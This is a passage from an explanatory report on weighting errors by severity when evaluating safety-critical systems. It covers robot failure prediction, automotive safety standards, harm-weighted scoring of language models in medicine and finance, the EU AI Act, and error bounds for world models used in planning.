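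In an earlier simulation, a safety-weighted version of the nuScenes score also correlated more strongly with collisions than the standard score did (0.925 against 0.806). When Liao and colleagues applied the weighted score to nine detectors, some apparent improvements shrank. The measure is their own, though, and other groups might weight the errors differently.

### Comparing systems at the same false-alarm rate

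Any warning system can catch more real dangers by warning more often, so evaluators have to check how many extra false alarms a new method raises before crediting it with better recall.

Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, weighted a simulated wheeled robot's failures by severity. The robot crossed a 20-metre square arena with eight obstacles 2,000 times. A model used one second of data to predict whether something would go wrong in the next five seconds. Straying more than 3 metres from the direct route had a weight of 1, coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle 5, and a collision 25.

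Ferzana compared three ways of training a simple model called logistic regression. The baseline corrected only for the rarity of failures. Fixed weighting gave each training example a weight of

*w* = 1 + 2*c*,

where *c* is the cost of what happened next. An ordinary moment has a weight of 1, a near-miss 11 and a collision 51. Adaptive weighting increased the weights further when the robot was moving fast, was close to an obstacle or had unreliable sensors. A near-miss could then have a weight anywhere from 8.5 to 121, before a rescaling that keeps the average weight at 1.

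High-severity recall is the share of cases with a cost of 5 or more that the model catches. The main simulation had no collisions, so here the measure covers only near-misses. The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to 1,000 typical moments, of which about 922 are uneventful and 39 come shortly before a near-miss.

| Training | High-severity recall | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 1,000 moments | Near-miss warnings not given |
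|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.851 | 0.143 | 132 | 5.8 |
| Fixed weighting | 0.985 | 0.333 | 307 | 0.6 |
| Adaptive weighting | 0.998 | 0.499 | 460 | 0.1 |

Switching from the baseline to fixed weighting adds about 33 false alarms for each additional warning before a near-miss. Switching from fixed to adaptive weighting adds about 300. Whether the additional warnings justify the false alarms depends on what the robot does after a warning. Slowing down for a moment is a minor delay, but a robot that stops at half of all uneventful moments will get little work done.

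To separate better prediction from more frequent warnings, Ferzana set the two weighted models to the same false-alarm rate of about 0.333. The settings came from robot runs that were not part of the final test. Adaptive weighting then had a recall of 0.986 and fixed weighting 0.984. Most of the earlier gain in recall, from 0.985 to 0.998, had come from warning more often.

The larger gain, from 0.851 to 0.985, did not get the same test, but the available evidence suggests that more frequent warnings explain much of it too. Lowering the baseline's warning threshold raised its recall to 0.918, with a false-alarm rate of 0.237. Fixed weighting also slightly reduced the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random moment before a failure than to a random uneventful one, from 0.943 to 0.934. But this measure covers route deviations as well as near-misses, so fixed weighting may still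 have improved the ranking of the serious cases.

More warnings can still be the right choice. The baseline gives a missed near-miss about the same weight as a missed detour, so its warning threshold may be badly set for a robot that works near people. Weighting errors by consequence can change the threshold, but adjusting it directly is simpler if that works equally well. The choice of model mattered more than the weighting here. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, detected 99.8 per cent of near-misses without this weighting, and 98 per cent of its warnings were correct.

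Ferzana also ran a harder simulation in which 108 of 600 runs ended in a collision. Fixed weighting raised recall for collisions from 0.850 to 0.966 and the false-alarm rate from 0.235 to 0.413. Adaptive weighting raised recall to 0.984 and the false-alarm rate to 0.799. Ferzana recommends fixed weighting for most uses, since adaptive weighting produces false alarms at about four out of five uneventful moments, which is defensible only where a collision would be catastrophic.

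### Road-vehicle standards

Carmakers already grade hazards by consequence under ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. As ISO (2022) notes in a comparison with the rules for motorcycles, the classification has three parameters:

- Severity runs from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for injuries that are likely to kill.
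- Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. It isn't the probability of the malfunction itself.
- Controllability runs from C1, where almost any driver could avoid the harm, to C3, where many could not.

In ISO 26262, the ratings for severity, exposure and controllability together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D. Higher levels require stricter development and testing. The standard uses a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer: 10 is level D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Below 7, normal quality management is enough.

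Suppose a fault could make a car brake fully on a clear motorway. A vehicle behind might hit it at high speed and kill someone (S3), motorway driving is common (E4), and the driver behind has little chance to react (C3). The total is 10, so the braking system needs level D. If a separate device limits false braking to a brief tap that almost any following driver can handle, controllability improves to C1, the total falls to 8, and the remaining hazard is rated level B.

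The levels are partly compensatory, because low exposure and easy control can offset high severity. A potentially fatal hazard with E1 and C1 totals only 5 and gets no integrity level. Like NASA's matrix for models, the scheme is used to decide how much care a system needs before anyone knows how often it will fail.

A detector can also miss a pedestrian when its hardware works and its program runs as written, for example because its training images contained too few people in low sun. ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) explicitly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when it is working normally. ISO 21448 covers this for systems that depend on sensors and software to interpret their surroundings, such as emergency braking and automated driving. It requires developers to look for situations in which the intended function isn't good enough, including ones they haven't yet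 thought of, and to reduce the risk.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both standards to AI components. Its introduction says that applications of AI vary too much, and change too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Developers must instead build an assurance argument for each project, which is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The work includes:

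- turning the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI component;
- checking the training and test data for gaps that could affect safety;
- testing the component alone and as part of the whole system;
- monitoring it on the road, and reviewing the argument as new evidence arrives.

The document includes a section on classifying errors by their effect on safety, so graded measures can be part of such an argument. But a developer still has to justify a maximum rate of missed pedestrians for the particular vehicle and the roads it is meant to drive on.

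ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which covers hazard analysis, is in its second edition. Its revision began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the certification company UL Solutions did not expect the new edition of the whole standard before 2027. ISO 21448 dates from 2022. ISO/PAS 8800 is in its first edition, from December 2024, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

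Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for choosing which errors to study more closely, but say the measures are not suitable for safety certification. A developer could use them to choose which of 3,000 missed cars to replay in a simulator, where the automated car can brake or swerve in response. The results of those tests could then serve as evidence in the assurance argument.

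## Harm-weighted scores for language models in medicine and regulated work

A language model, a network trained to produce text, can make too many kinds of mistakes for anyone to score each one in advance, as clinicians did for pairs of glucose values. Researchers usually sort the questions or the errors into a few classes of harm and give each class a weight. The weighted error rate is the total weight of the wrong answers divided by the total weight of all answers. With equal weights, it is the ordinary error rate.

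Weighting errors by harm could change which system ranks highest, or how much work people let a system do unchecked. Recent studies of language models found that it changed the rankings little, but one of them found that it greatly changed the amount of unchecked work.

### When weights can change a ranking

In an invented test, three systems answer 900 questions where a mistake would be minor and 100 where it would be grave.

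| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 80 | 120 | 130 |
| Grave errors | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Error rate, equal weights | 10.0% | 15.0% | 14.0% |
| Error rate, grave questions count 4 times | 12.3% | 18.5% | 13.1% |
| Error rate, grave questions count 9 times | 14.4% | 21.7% | 12.2% |

System B makes 1.5 times as many errors of each kind as system A, so its weighted error rate is 1.5 times as high whatever the weights. Any system that makes fewer errors of both kinds than another ranks higher, again whatever the weights. Rankings therefore don't change when grave and minor errors rise and fall together across systems, which is likely when some systems are better overall than others.

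System C makes more minor errors than A but only half as many grave ones. As with the smoke alarms, which system ranks higher depends on the weight given to grave errors. C becomes better than A once a grave error counts more than 5 times as much as a minor one.

Weights can also matter when the ranking stays the same. B is behind A at every weight in the table, but if a hospital accepts error rates of up to 20 per cent, B passes at a weight of 4 and fails at a weight of 9. B's error rate rises with the weight because it is wrong on 30 per cent of the grave questions and only 13 per cent of the minor ones. If it were equally accurate on both, changing the weight would not change its error rate.

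### How many medical image questions can go unchecked?

In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) asked how many of a model's answers about medical images a hospital could accept without a human check. They tested five models on questions from three public collections and used various methods to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The hospital could then accept answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person.

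An appendix sorts 41 types of question into three tiers of harm. In one collection, diagnosing a disease is in the top tier and grading the quality of an image is in the bottom one. The appendix compares equal weights with weights of 1, 2 and 4, and of 1, 3 and 9. For each method, it calculates the largest share of the weighted workload the hospital could accept with a weighted error rate of at most 20 per cent.

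| Collection and method | Equal weights | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE, BICR | 34.6% | 24.6% | 19.9% |
| SLAKE, P(True) | 29.5% | 20.9% | 16.3% |
| SLAKE, word likelihood | 25.1% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| SLAKE, InternalInspector | 23.8% | 16.5% | 13.3% |
| SLAKE, word entropy | 22.2% | 15.2% | 11.8% |
| GMAI-MMBench, word likelihood | 10.9% | 12.0% | 12.4% |
| GMAI-MMBench, BICR | 4.5% | 6.9% | 7.7% |

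BICR and InternalInspector are small networks trained on the model's internal activity. P(True) comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct, and the two word measures use the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. On SLAKE, a collection of questions about X-rays and scans, the steepest weights cut every method's share by 42 to 52 per cent. InternalInspector overtook word likelihood, but the order otherwise stayed the same.

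On GMAI-MMBench, which covers more than forty clinical tasks, the share of work the methods could accept rose slightly, because the models' accuracy rose from 38 per cent in the lowest tier of harm to 50 per cent in the highest. On SLAKE, accuracy fell from 79 to 43 per cent, so the same weights counted against the models. In the third collection, which covers pathology images, no method could accept even 2 per cent of the work under any of the weights.

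On SLAKE, the share of the workload that BICR accepts falls from 34.6 per cent with equal weights to 19.9 per cent with the steepest weights. This fall overstates the extra work for people, because the shares are of the weighted workload, not the number of questions. Few of the answers accepted with equal weights are in the highest tier, so the steepest weights would lower the share to about 28 per cent even if BICR accepted the same answers. Only the further fall to 19.9 per cent comes from accepting fewer answers. If the mix of accepted questions stayed the same, BICR would accept about 25 per cent of all questions, and people would have to check roughly 75 per cent instead of 65.

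The ranking was also less stable under a stricter limit. With a maximum error rate of 10 per cent, InternalInspector came last of the five methods on SLAKE with equal weights, at 9.1 per cent. With the steepest weights, it tied with BICR for first place at 5.0 per cent, while P(True) fell from 9.5 per cent to zero. The margins of error are wide, so chance may explain part of these changes.

All these shares are upper limits, because Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose each threshold using the same answers on which they measured it. A hospital would have to set the threshold from earlier questions and would want some assurance that it would hold for later ones. In the main part of the study, which used equal weights, a threshold with a 95 per cent guarantee let BICR accept only 6.0 per cent of SLAKE answers, pooled across the five models. Requiring a guarantee therefore reduced the share of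 answers accepted far more than the steepest weights did. The tiers are also provisional, because a language model drafted them and the researchers reviewed them without a clinician.

### Why some weights have little effect

With some sets of questions, weighting errors by harm hardly changes the error rate. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested answers to 150 questions about British building regulations. Questions about life safety had a weight of 3, those about compliance 2, and general ones 1. Over the test runs, weighting raised the error rate by about 4 per cent on average, so a rate of 20 per cent would become about 20.8 per cent.

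The weights could have raised the error rate by at most about 17 per cent. They add up to 386 across 150 questions, an average of 2.57, so even if every error had been on a life-safety question, which had the highest weight of 3, the weighted rate would have been only 3 / 2.57, or about 1.17, times the ordinary one. For the weights to reach that total, at least 86 of the questions must have had the highest weight. When most questions on a test concern grave matters, the ordinary error rate already measures mainly grave errors.

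In 87 of the 95 runs with full records, the difference between the run's two error rates was too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that errors were only slightly concentrated on the dangerous questions. It doesn't show whether the weights would change a choice between systems, because each comparison was within a single run.

*OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared systems on a test that imitates a molecular tumour board, a meeting where specialists choose a cancer treatment based partly on the tumour's genetics. The test has 500 invented lung cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment. A system must label the treatment as supported, partially supported, or unsupported, or indicate that there is too little information. "Partially supported" means the drug suits the tumour but a doctor must first consider something else, such as the patient's frailty.

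The Safety Score runs from 0 to 100 and has six parts:

| What the system should do | Weight |
|---|---|
| Avoid approving unsupported treatments | 0.30 |
| Refer the right cases to a doctor | 0.20 |
| Notice missing information | 0.20 |
| Catch drugs that don't match the tumour's genetics | 0.15 |
| Catch treatments based on unsuitable genetic findings | 0.10 |
| Catch recommendations that leave out important cautions | 0.05 |

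The researchers tested a rule-based program of their own and eight setups of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both models from 2024. They then moved each weight up or down by 0.05 and adjusted the others to keep the total at 1. The ranking of the nine systems never changed.

However, this test covers only small changes to the weights of errors that the score already includes. The most accurate GPT-4o setup scored 90.1, close to the rule-based program's 92.4, but it mislabelled all 60 partially supported treatments, while the program got 56 of them right. GPT-4o approved 31 of the 60 without any caution and rejected the other 29 as unsupported.

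The part of the score that covers these cases deducts 2.6 points for the 31 approvals and nothing for the 29 rejections, because any label except "supported" counts as catching the problem. A system that rejected all 60 suitable drugs would get full marks for this part. Small changes to the weights can't reveal this fault, because no part of the score gives credit for the correct label.

The program's advantage may be smaller with real patients, because it checks treatments against the same kinds of evidence that the researchers used to build the cases. Two oncologists who labelled 50 of the cases disagreed with each other, mostly about whether a case lacked information or the treatment needed adjusting.

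### How a total can hide a grave error

The same GPT-4o setup approved 3 of the 180 unsupported treatments. These approvals lowered its Safety Score by half a point out of 100 through the most heavily weighted component. Identifying missing information in two more of the 60 cases designed to test this would have added 0.67 points, more than offsetting the loss. The Safety Score is therefore the kind of compensatory score that Temple criticized.

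Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, develops this objection for programs that read invoices and bank statements. The weighted loss for such a program is

L_crit = Σ *w_f* *e_f* / Σ *w_f*,

where *w_f* is the weight of a field, such as the date or the amount due, and *e_f* is its error, from 0 for a correct field to 1 for a completely wrong one.

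Suppose a program reads an invoice's amount due of 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 and gets every other field right. The amount due has a weight of 20 and each other field has a weight of 1. The customer overpays by 11,250.00 however many fields the invoice has, but the weighted loss falls as the number of fields grows. If the invoice has 30 other fields, the loss is 20/50, or 40 per cent. If it has 380, because the customer bought many small items, the loss is 20/400, or 5 per cent.

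Lonkar also proves that no choice of weights fully removes the problem if the critical part of the score has a weight below 1. If that weight is 0.3, a program that fails the critical part completely and is perfect on everything else scores 0.7, which beats a program that scores 0.6 on every part. If the weight rises to 0.9, the first program scores 0.1 and can beat only programs with very poor totals. Heavy weights therefore make the problem much smaller, but a good total still doesn't guarantee that the critical part is good enough.

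The proposed remedy begins with a separate error rate for critical fields:

critical error rate = critical fields with an error / all critical fields.

Adding 350 harmless fields to the invoice no longer hides the wrong amount. A missing amount, or one attached to the wrong invoice, also counts as an error. But this rate is still an average, so accurate dates could offset wrong account numbers. Lonkar therefore sets a separate maximum for each kind of critical error, including wrong amounts, signs, currencies and account numbers. A program must stay within every maximum, however high its total score, and must also reach a minimum total. The total may then be used to rank the programs that pass.

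These limits are slightly more lenient than the FDA's bans on certain glucose errors, because a program can make a single mistake in a large test and still meet them. But to show with 95 per cent confidence that wrong amounts occur in at most 1 field in 1,000, a tester still needs 2,995 amounts in a row without an error. To show with 95 per cent confidence that five such limits all hold, the tester needs 4,603 for each, using a standard correction. If many invoices come from the same supplier and share a layout, the tester needs even more, because the program will tend to get them all right or all wrong.

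The framework is purely theoretical, so there are no results on how many programs would pass. People would still have to decide which fields are critical, which depends on the use. A wrong date may be a minor problem in a search index but could be serious if it sets a legal deadline.

### Choosing which answers a person checks

Weights can also determine which answers need checking. Suppose a program is right about a field with probability *q*, a mistake costs *L*, and a check costs *c*. Checkers make mistakes too, so a share *r* of the checked fields is still wrong. Lonkar shows that a check has the lower expected cost when

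*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

For example, suppose 1 per cent of fields are still wrong after a person checks them. If a mistake in an item's description costs 5 times as much as a check, a person should check the description when the program's confidence is below 79 per cent. If a mistake in the amount due costs 100 times as much as a check, the threshold is 98 per cent. When the program's confidence is 95 per cent for both fields, it can enter the description without a check, but a person should check the amount.

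In this example, the threshold never rises above 99 per cent, however serious a mistake is, because checkers leave 1 per cent of fields wrong. The rule also needs a reliable probability for the whole decision. A program may assign a probability close to 1 to every digit in an amount and still put the amount in the wrong column, recording a payment as a receipt.

Lonkar argues that if a company has too few checkers to follow the rule, the program doesn't qualify for automatic use, and the company must not relax its limits after seeing the test errors.

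### Harm from advice that a model leaves out

A medical program that recommended nothing could easily meet a limit on harmful recommendations, even if its patients needed treatment. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) also counted the harm from failing to recommend needed care. They took 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug.

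Three doctors rated each action on a nine-point scale, from actions that would harm the patient to actions that would be harmful to leave out. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it severe. If two rated it severe and the third rated it moderate, it counted as moderate. This rule avoids averaging, which hid disagreement in the glucose grids, but it probably undercounts severe errors.

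Across the 100 cases, the best of 31 models made about 12 severe errors and the worst made about 40. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up about half of all harmful errors but 77 per cent of the severe ones.

For comparison, the researchers scored a hypothetical program that always reassured the patient and recommended nothing else. It made 29 severe errors, fewer than the worst models, but these were spread across about 29 cases, whereas no model made severe errors in more than about 22. Doing nothing is therefore safer than the worst models if we count severe errors, but more dangerous than any model if we count patients exposed to at least one.

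The study's main safety score works by case. It adds up the weights of the errors in a case but stops at the weight of one severe error:

case safety = 1 − min(*w_sev*, Σ *w_h* *c_h*) / *w_sev*.

Here *c_h* is the number of errors of severity *h*, *w_h* is the weight of each, and *w_sev* is the weight of a severe error. One severe error reduces the score for a case to 0, and good advice elsewhere in the case can't raise it. The final score is still compensatory, because it is an average over cases. Further errors in a case after the first severe one don't change the score. For example, two severe errors in one case and no errors in another give an average of 50 per cent, while one severe error in each gives 0.

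The models' scores ranged from 46 to 70 per cent, and more caution did not always improve them. GPT-5 tended to avoid doubtful recommendations, and its safety score improved when Wu and colleagues prompted it to recommend more. The same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe, because it already recommended a great deal. If only omissions were counted, any model that recommended more would score better, much as the robot that warned more often scored better on recall until Ferzana matched the false-alarm rates.

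The safety rankings only partly followed general benchmarks. The correlation was 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. These benchmarks therefore account for about 37 and 41 per cent of the variation in safety, respectively. Safety had no statistically significant correlation with MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, so a hospital that chose a model by its MedQA score could easily miss a safer one.

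The benchmarks also use different questions, so this doesn't show that harm weights change rankings. A fair test would rank the same answers with different weights, as the researchers did for a 2026 revision of the study. They settled on weights of 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe harm, the lowest at which small changes made little difference to the ranking. This makes the ranking more dependable, but it isn't evidence that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one.

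A rule allowing no severe errors would have excluded all 31 models. Excluding them would protect patients only if the care they received instead were safer. On 30 of the cases, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than ten generalist doctors working without AI. The cases were written consultations about mostly non-urgent problems, so the comparison may not apply to a hospital ward.

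### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law largely lets providers of high-risk AI systems choose how to measure accuracy. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't set a minimum level, specify a metric, or require providers to weight errors by severity, so they may state an ordinary error rate.

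Severity matters more under Article 9, which requires providers to manage the risks of a high-risk system. They must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance to suit its purpose. Since risk under the Act includes severity, a provider whose system sometimes approves the wrong cancer drug would find it hard to justify the remaining risk with a single average. But the Act doesn't prescribe weights, separate error rates or hard limits.

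Article 15 does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, which include many medical devices. A program that only reads invoices would usually not be high-risk, so a company could adopt Lonkar's limits for it but would not have to.

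## World models used for planning

A world model predicts what will follow from an agent's actions. In recent robots, it is usually a trained neural network. A robot that plans several steps ahead uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so an early mistake can make every later prediction wrong.

A robot can plan with a world model by repeating five steps:

1. It estimates its present state from its cameras and other sensors.
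2. It proposes many possible sequences of actions.
3. For each sequence, the world model predicts the next state, then the state after that, and so on.
4. The robot scores the predicted futures, for example by how soon it arrives and whether it hits anything.
5. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then looks again.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes two other uses of world models. An agent can learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by practising inside the model. It may no longer need the model after that, but the policy can keep the model's biases. Developers can also use a world model to test or rank other systems.

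### How a local error reaches an action

Suppose a world model misjudges a cart's position by 1 centimetre per step. If the errors simply add up, the prediction is half a metre out after 50 steps. But some systems amplify errors. For example, a tall load that starts to lean will lean further. If the existing error also grows by 10 per cent per step, the prediction is 11.6 metres out after 50 steps. A robot that observes the cart again after each action removes much of the accumulated error, but it has still chosen that action using a bad long-range prediction.

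The error may also start before the prediction step. In a hypothetical example from Wang and colleagues, a robot approaches an obstacle hidden from its view. Its internal state loses the obstacle's location, so the world model predicts a clear path. The planner chooses that path, and a delay in carrying out the action leaves too little time to stop. A developer who tested only the prediction step might find nothing wrong, because the prediction would have been correct if the path were empty.

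Wang and colleagues therefore follow errors through six stages: observations, state and memory, prediction, planning, action, and feedback. The last stage matters because the robot may learn from the results of its mistakes. They also warn that some world models keep only the information needed to predict rewards. Such a model can represent two situations identically even though an action is safe in one and dangerous in the other.

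Planning adds its own bias because the planner picks the plan with the best predicted result, and a plan can rank first because the model overestimates its result. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The model will then overestimate the top-ranked plan by about 12.5 points on average.

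### The simulation lemma

The standard result on how much these errors can matter is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It compares the real value of a policy with the value that the world model predicts for it. The value is the expected total of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. When the model has the rewards exactly right, the lemma is

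|V − V̂| ≤ γ × ε_T × R_max / (2 × (1 − γ)²).

The symbols are:

- V is the policy's real value from some starting state, and V̂ is the value that the model predicts from the same state.
- γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. A reward *t* steps ahead counts γ^*t* times as much as one now.
- R_max is the largest reward for a single step. The smallest is 0.
- ε_T is the transition error. For each state and action, take the difference between the real and the predicted probability of each possible next state, ignore the signs, and add the differences up. The transition error is a limit that this sum never exceeds.

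Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give this form for a maximum reward of 1, and *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) shows the maximum reward explicitly in the formula. Both papers also include a term for errors in the rewards.

The formula follows from two facts. First, if the transition error is 0.01, the model puts at most half a per cent of the probability on the wrong next states in any one step. Second, being in the wrong state can reduce the total reward by at most the whole future value, which is R_max / (1 − γ). With a discount of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, each step can therefore add at most 0.99 × 0.005 × 100, or 0.495, to the error. Summing this over all future steps, with discounting, multiplies it by 100 and gives 49.5.

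The table shows the results for a transition error of 0.01 and a maximum reward of 1. The effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans.

| Discount | Effective horizon | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

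With a discount factor of 0.9, the model's error can change the value by at most 4.5 per cent of the maximum possible value. At 0.99, the limit for the same model is almost half the maximum. At 0.999, it is about five times the maximum, so the lemma gives no information.

The original lemma goes wrong over long horizons because it adds the same half per cent of error at every step, so beyond 200 steps the total exceeds 100 per cent of the probability. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and predicted probabilities. At least 99.5 per cent of the overlap survives each step, so at least about 61 per cent is left after 100 steps, and the overlap never falls below zero.

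No formula that uses only these quantities can improve on Lobel and Parr's bound, because they found a case that reaches it. A hypothetical robot earns 1 point per step on a path and nothing in a ditch, which it can't leave. The robot never slips, but its model predicts a 0.5% chance of slipping into the ditch at each step, so at a discount factor of 0.99 the model predicts a value of 66.9 instead of 100.

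### Why the bound rarely settles acceptance

A developer could make the bound part of an acceptance rule, for example by requiring that the value can't be wrong by more than 5 points out of 100. At a discount of 0.99, this requires a transition error of no more than about 0.001. Checking this for one action with two equally likely outcomes takes nearly 4 million trials. The developer would have to repeat the check for every other state and action, including those the robot will probably never encounter.

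The transition error also ignores distance. If a model predicts that a cart will stop at one exact point, and the cart stops a millimetre further on, the real and predicted outcomes don't overlap. The transition error is then 2, its maximum, just as it would be if the cart had stopped a kilometre away. The Brier score has the same problem. When the right answer is eight planets, it gives equally confident predictions of nine and nine billion the same score.

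Other versions of the lemma do measure distance. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, use the largest distance ε between the predicted and the actual next state. For an agent that takes the same action whatever it sees, and with exact rewards, their bound is

γ × L_r × ε / ((1 − γ) × (1 − γ × L_f)).

Here L_r limits how fast the reward can change with position, and L_f limits how much a small difference between two states can grow in one step. Suppose the discount is 0.9, the reward changes by at most 1 point per metre, and the model is wrong by at most 1 centimetre. If differences don't grow (L_f = 1), the bound is 0.9 points. If they can grow by 10 per cent per step, it is 9 points. If they can grow by 12 per cent, the formula no longer gives a bound.

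Timor and colleagues compared the full version of this bound with the actual error in 525 simulated cases. The bound always held, but it was usually far above the actual error. The median ratio of bound to error was about 29 on one set of problems, 286 on the other, and 65 overall. A developer can't safely divide the bound by 65 to correct for this, because in the worst cases the actual error came within about 0.1 per cent of the bound. Since the bound is usually too high, a model that fails an acceptance rule based on it may still be good enough, but the developer needs other evidence to find out.

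### When a model reverses a choice

Regret is the value lost by following the policy chosen with a wrong model instead of the best policy. It is the loss that matters for the choice, because an error in the predicted value does no harm by itself if a robot still picks the best plan. In this invented example, a delivery robot uses one of two models to choose a route.

| Route | Real value | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
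|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80 | 110 | 80 |
| Yard | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| Ramp | 60 | 90 | 85 |
| Average error | | 30 | 8.3 |
| Route chosen | | corridor | ramp |
| Regret | | 0 | 20 |

Model A has the larger error but causes no regret, because it overestimates every route equally. Lobel and Parr show that regret is at most twice their bound, since the model may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the one chosen. In the case with a discount of 0.99, this allows regret of up to 66 points out of 100.

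*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. If the agent can adjust its policy freely, even within a small range, nearly every imperfect model is exploitable. The only exceptions are models that rank all the policies in their true order, and cases where all the policies have equal value. A rule that rejects any model with a wrong ranking would therefore reject almost every world model.

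The paper then grades the reversals by size. A model passes at tolerance ε if there are no two policies where reality favours one by more than ε while the model favours the other by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, every model with a given accuracy passes if the effective horizon is no longer than

H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2,

where δ is half the transition error. For a transition error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1 point, the safe horizon is about 15 steps. A model that is ten times as accurate extends it only to about 46 steps. Raising the tolerance to 10 points extends it to about 50.

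A developer can therefore adjust how far ahead the agent plans instead of changing the model. But a short horizon can be dangerous too. With an effective horizon of 15 steps, an accident 100 steps ahead counts for about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. The formula describes the worst case, so a model used beyond the safe horizon may not cause any large reversals.

### Errors on the safe side

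The simulation lemma gives the same bound for a model that includes a ditch where there is none and for one that omits a real ditch, though these errors have very different consequences for safety. Suppose a robot must choose between walking 100 steps beside a ditch and making a long detour, and takes the detour if the predicted chance of falling in is above 10 per cent. The real chance of falling in is 0.5 per cent per step, or about 39 per cent for the whole path. If a model puts the chance at 2 per cent per step, it predicts 87 per cent for the whole path, and the robot takes the detour. If a model puts it at zero, the robot walks beside the ditch. The first model leads to the right choice even though its error per step is three times as large as the second's.

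*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) states when a model with errors is still safe to use. In the paper, a robot learns about its surroundings by moving through them and must never break a safety rule while doing so. Its model predicts a set of possible next states for each action. The robot takes an action only if it could stay safe from every state in the set.

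Normally this method requires the set to contain the actual next state. Yang and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough, using a danger value for each state. If the soonest possible violation of the safety rule is *N* steps away, the danger is γ^*N*. With a discount of 0.9, a violation 5 steps away gives a danger of 0.59, one 20 steps away gives 0.12, and a state from which the robot can always stay safe has a danger of 0. The condition is that, for every state and action, the worst next state in the model's set is at least as dangerous as the actual next state. (Their text says the model's value must be "lower", but their formula requires it to be at least as high, which is the safe direction.)

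Suppose a model predicts that a forklift will stop between 1.0 and 1.5 metres from the edge of a loading dock. If the forklift stops at 2.0 metres, the prediction was wrong, but the forklift is safe because the model predicted a stop closer to the edge. If it stops at 0.8 metres, the error is smaller but in the dangerous direction.

An error can be conservative about one danger but not about another. A car that overestimates how close the vehicle in front is will brake early, which makes hitting that vehicle less likely but may surprise the driver behind. The danger value can account for this only if the safety rule covers both kinds of collision. The condition is also hard to check beforehand, because the developer would have to know the actual next state for every action. Crater was conservative in its tests, but nobody knew whether that would hold for a much larger piece of foam.

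Too much caution can make a model useless. Yang and colleagues' robot needs an upper limit on how sharply its surroundings can change from one place to the next to predict what will happen in places it hasn't visited. The robot may rely on a false prediction if the limit is too low, but it learns almost nothing from where it has been if the limit is too high. The table gives the share of all safe combinations of state and action that the robot identified in a simple simulated task with two state variables.

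| Assumed limit | Share of the safe combinations found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 (the true value) | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

Yang and colleagues report no violations in any of their three tasks, all of which were small simulations. With their default settings, the robot found 52 per cent of the safe combinations for a pendulum and 96 per cent for a simple vehicle with an obstacle. An overestimate of 10 per cent did no harm, but one of 16 per cent made the robot nearly useless. The computing time can grow with the cube of the number of combinations, so ten times as many could take up to a thousand times as long.

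### Lowering the safety estimate during use

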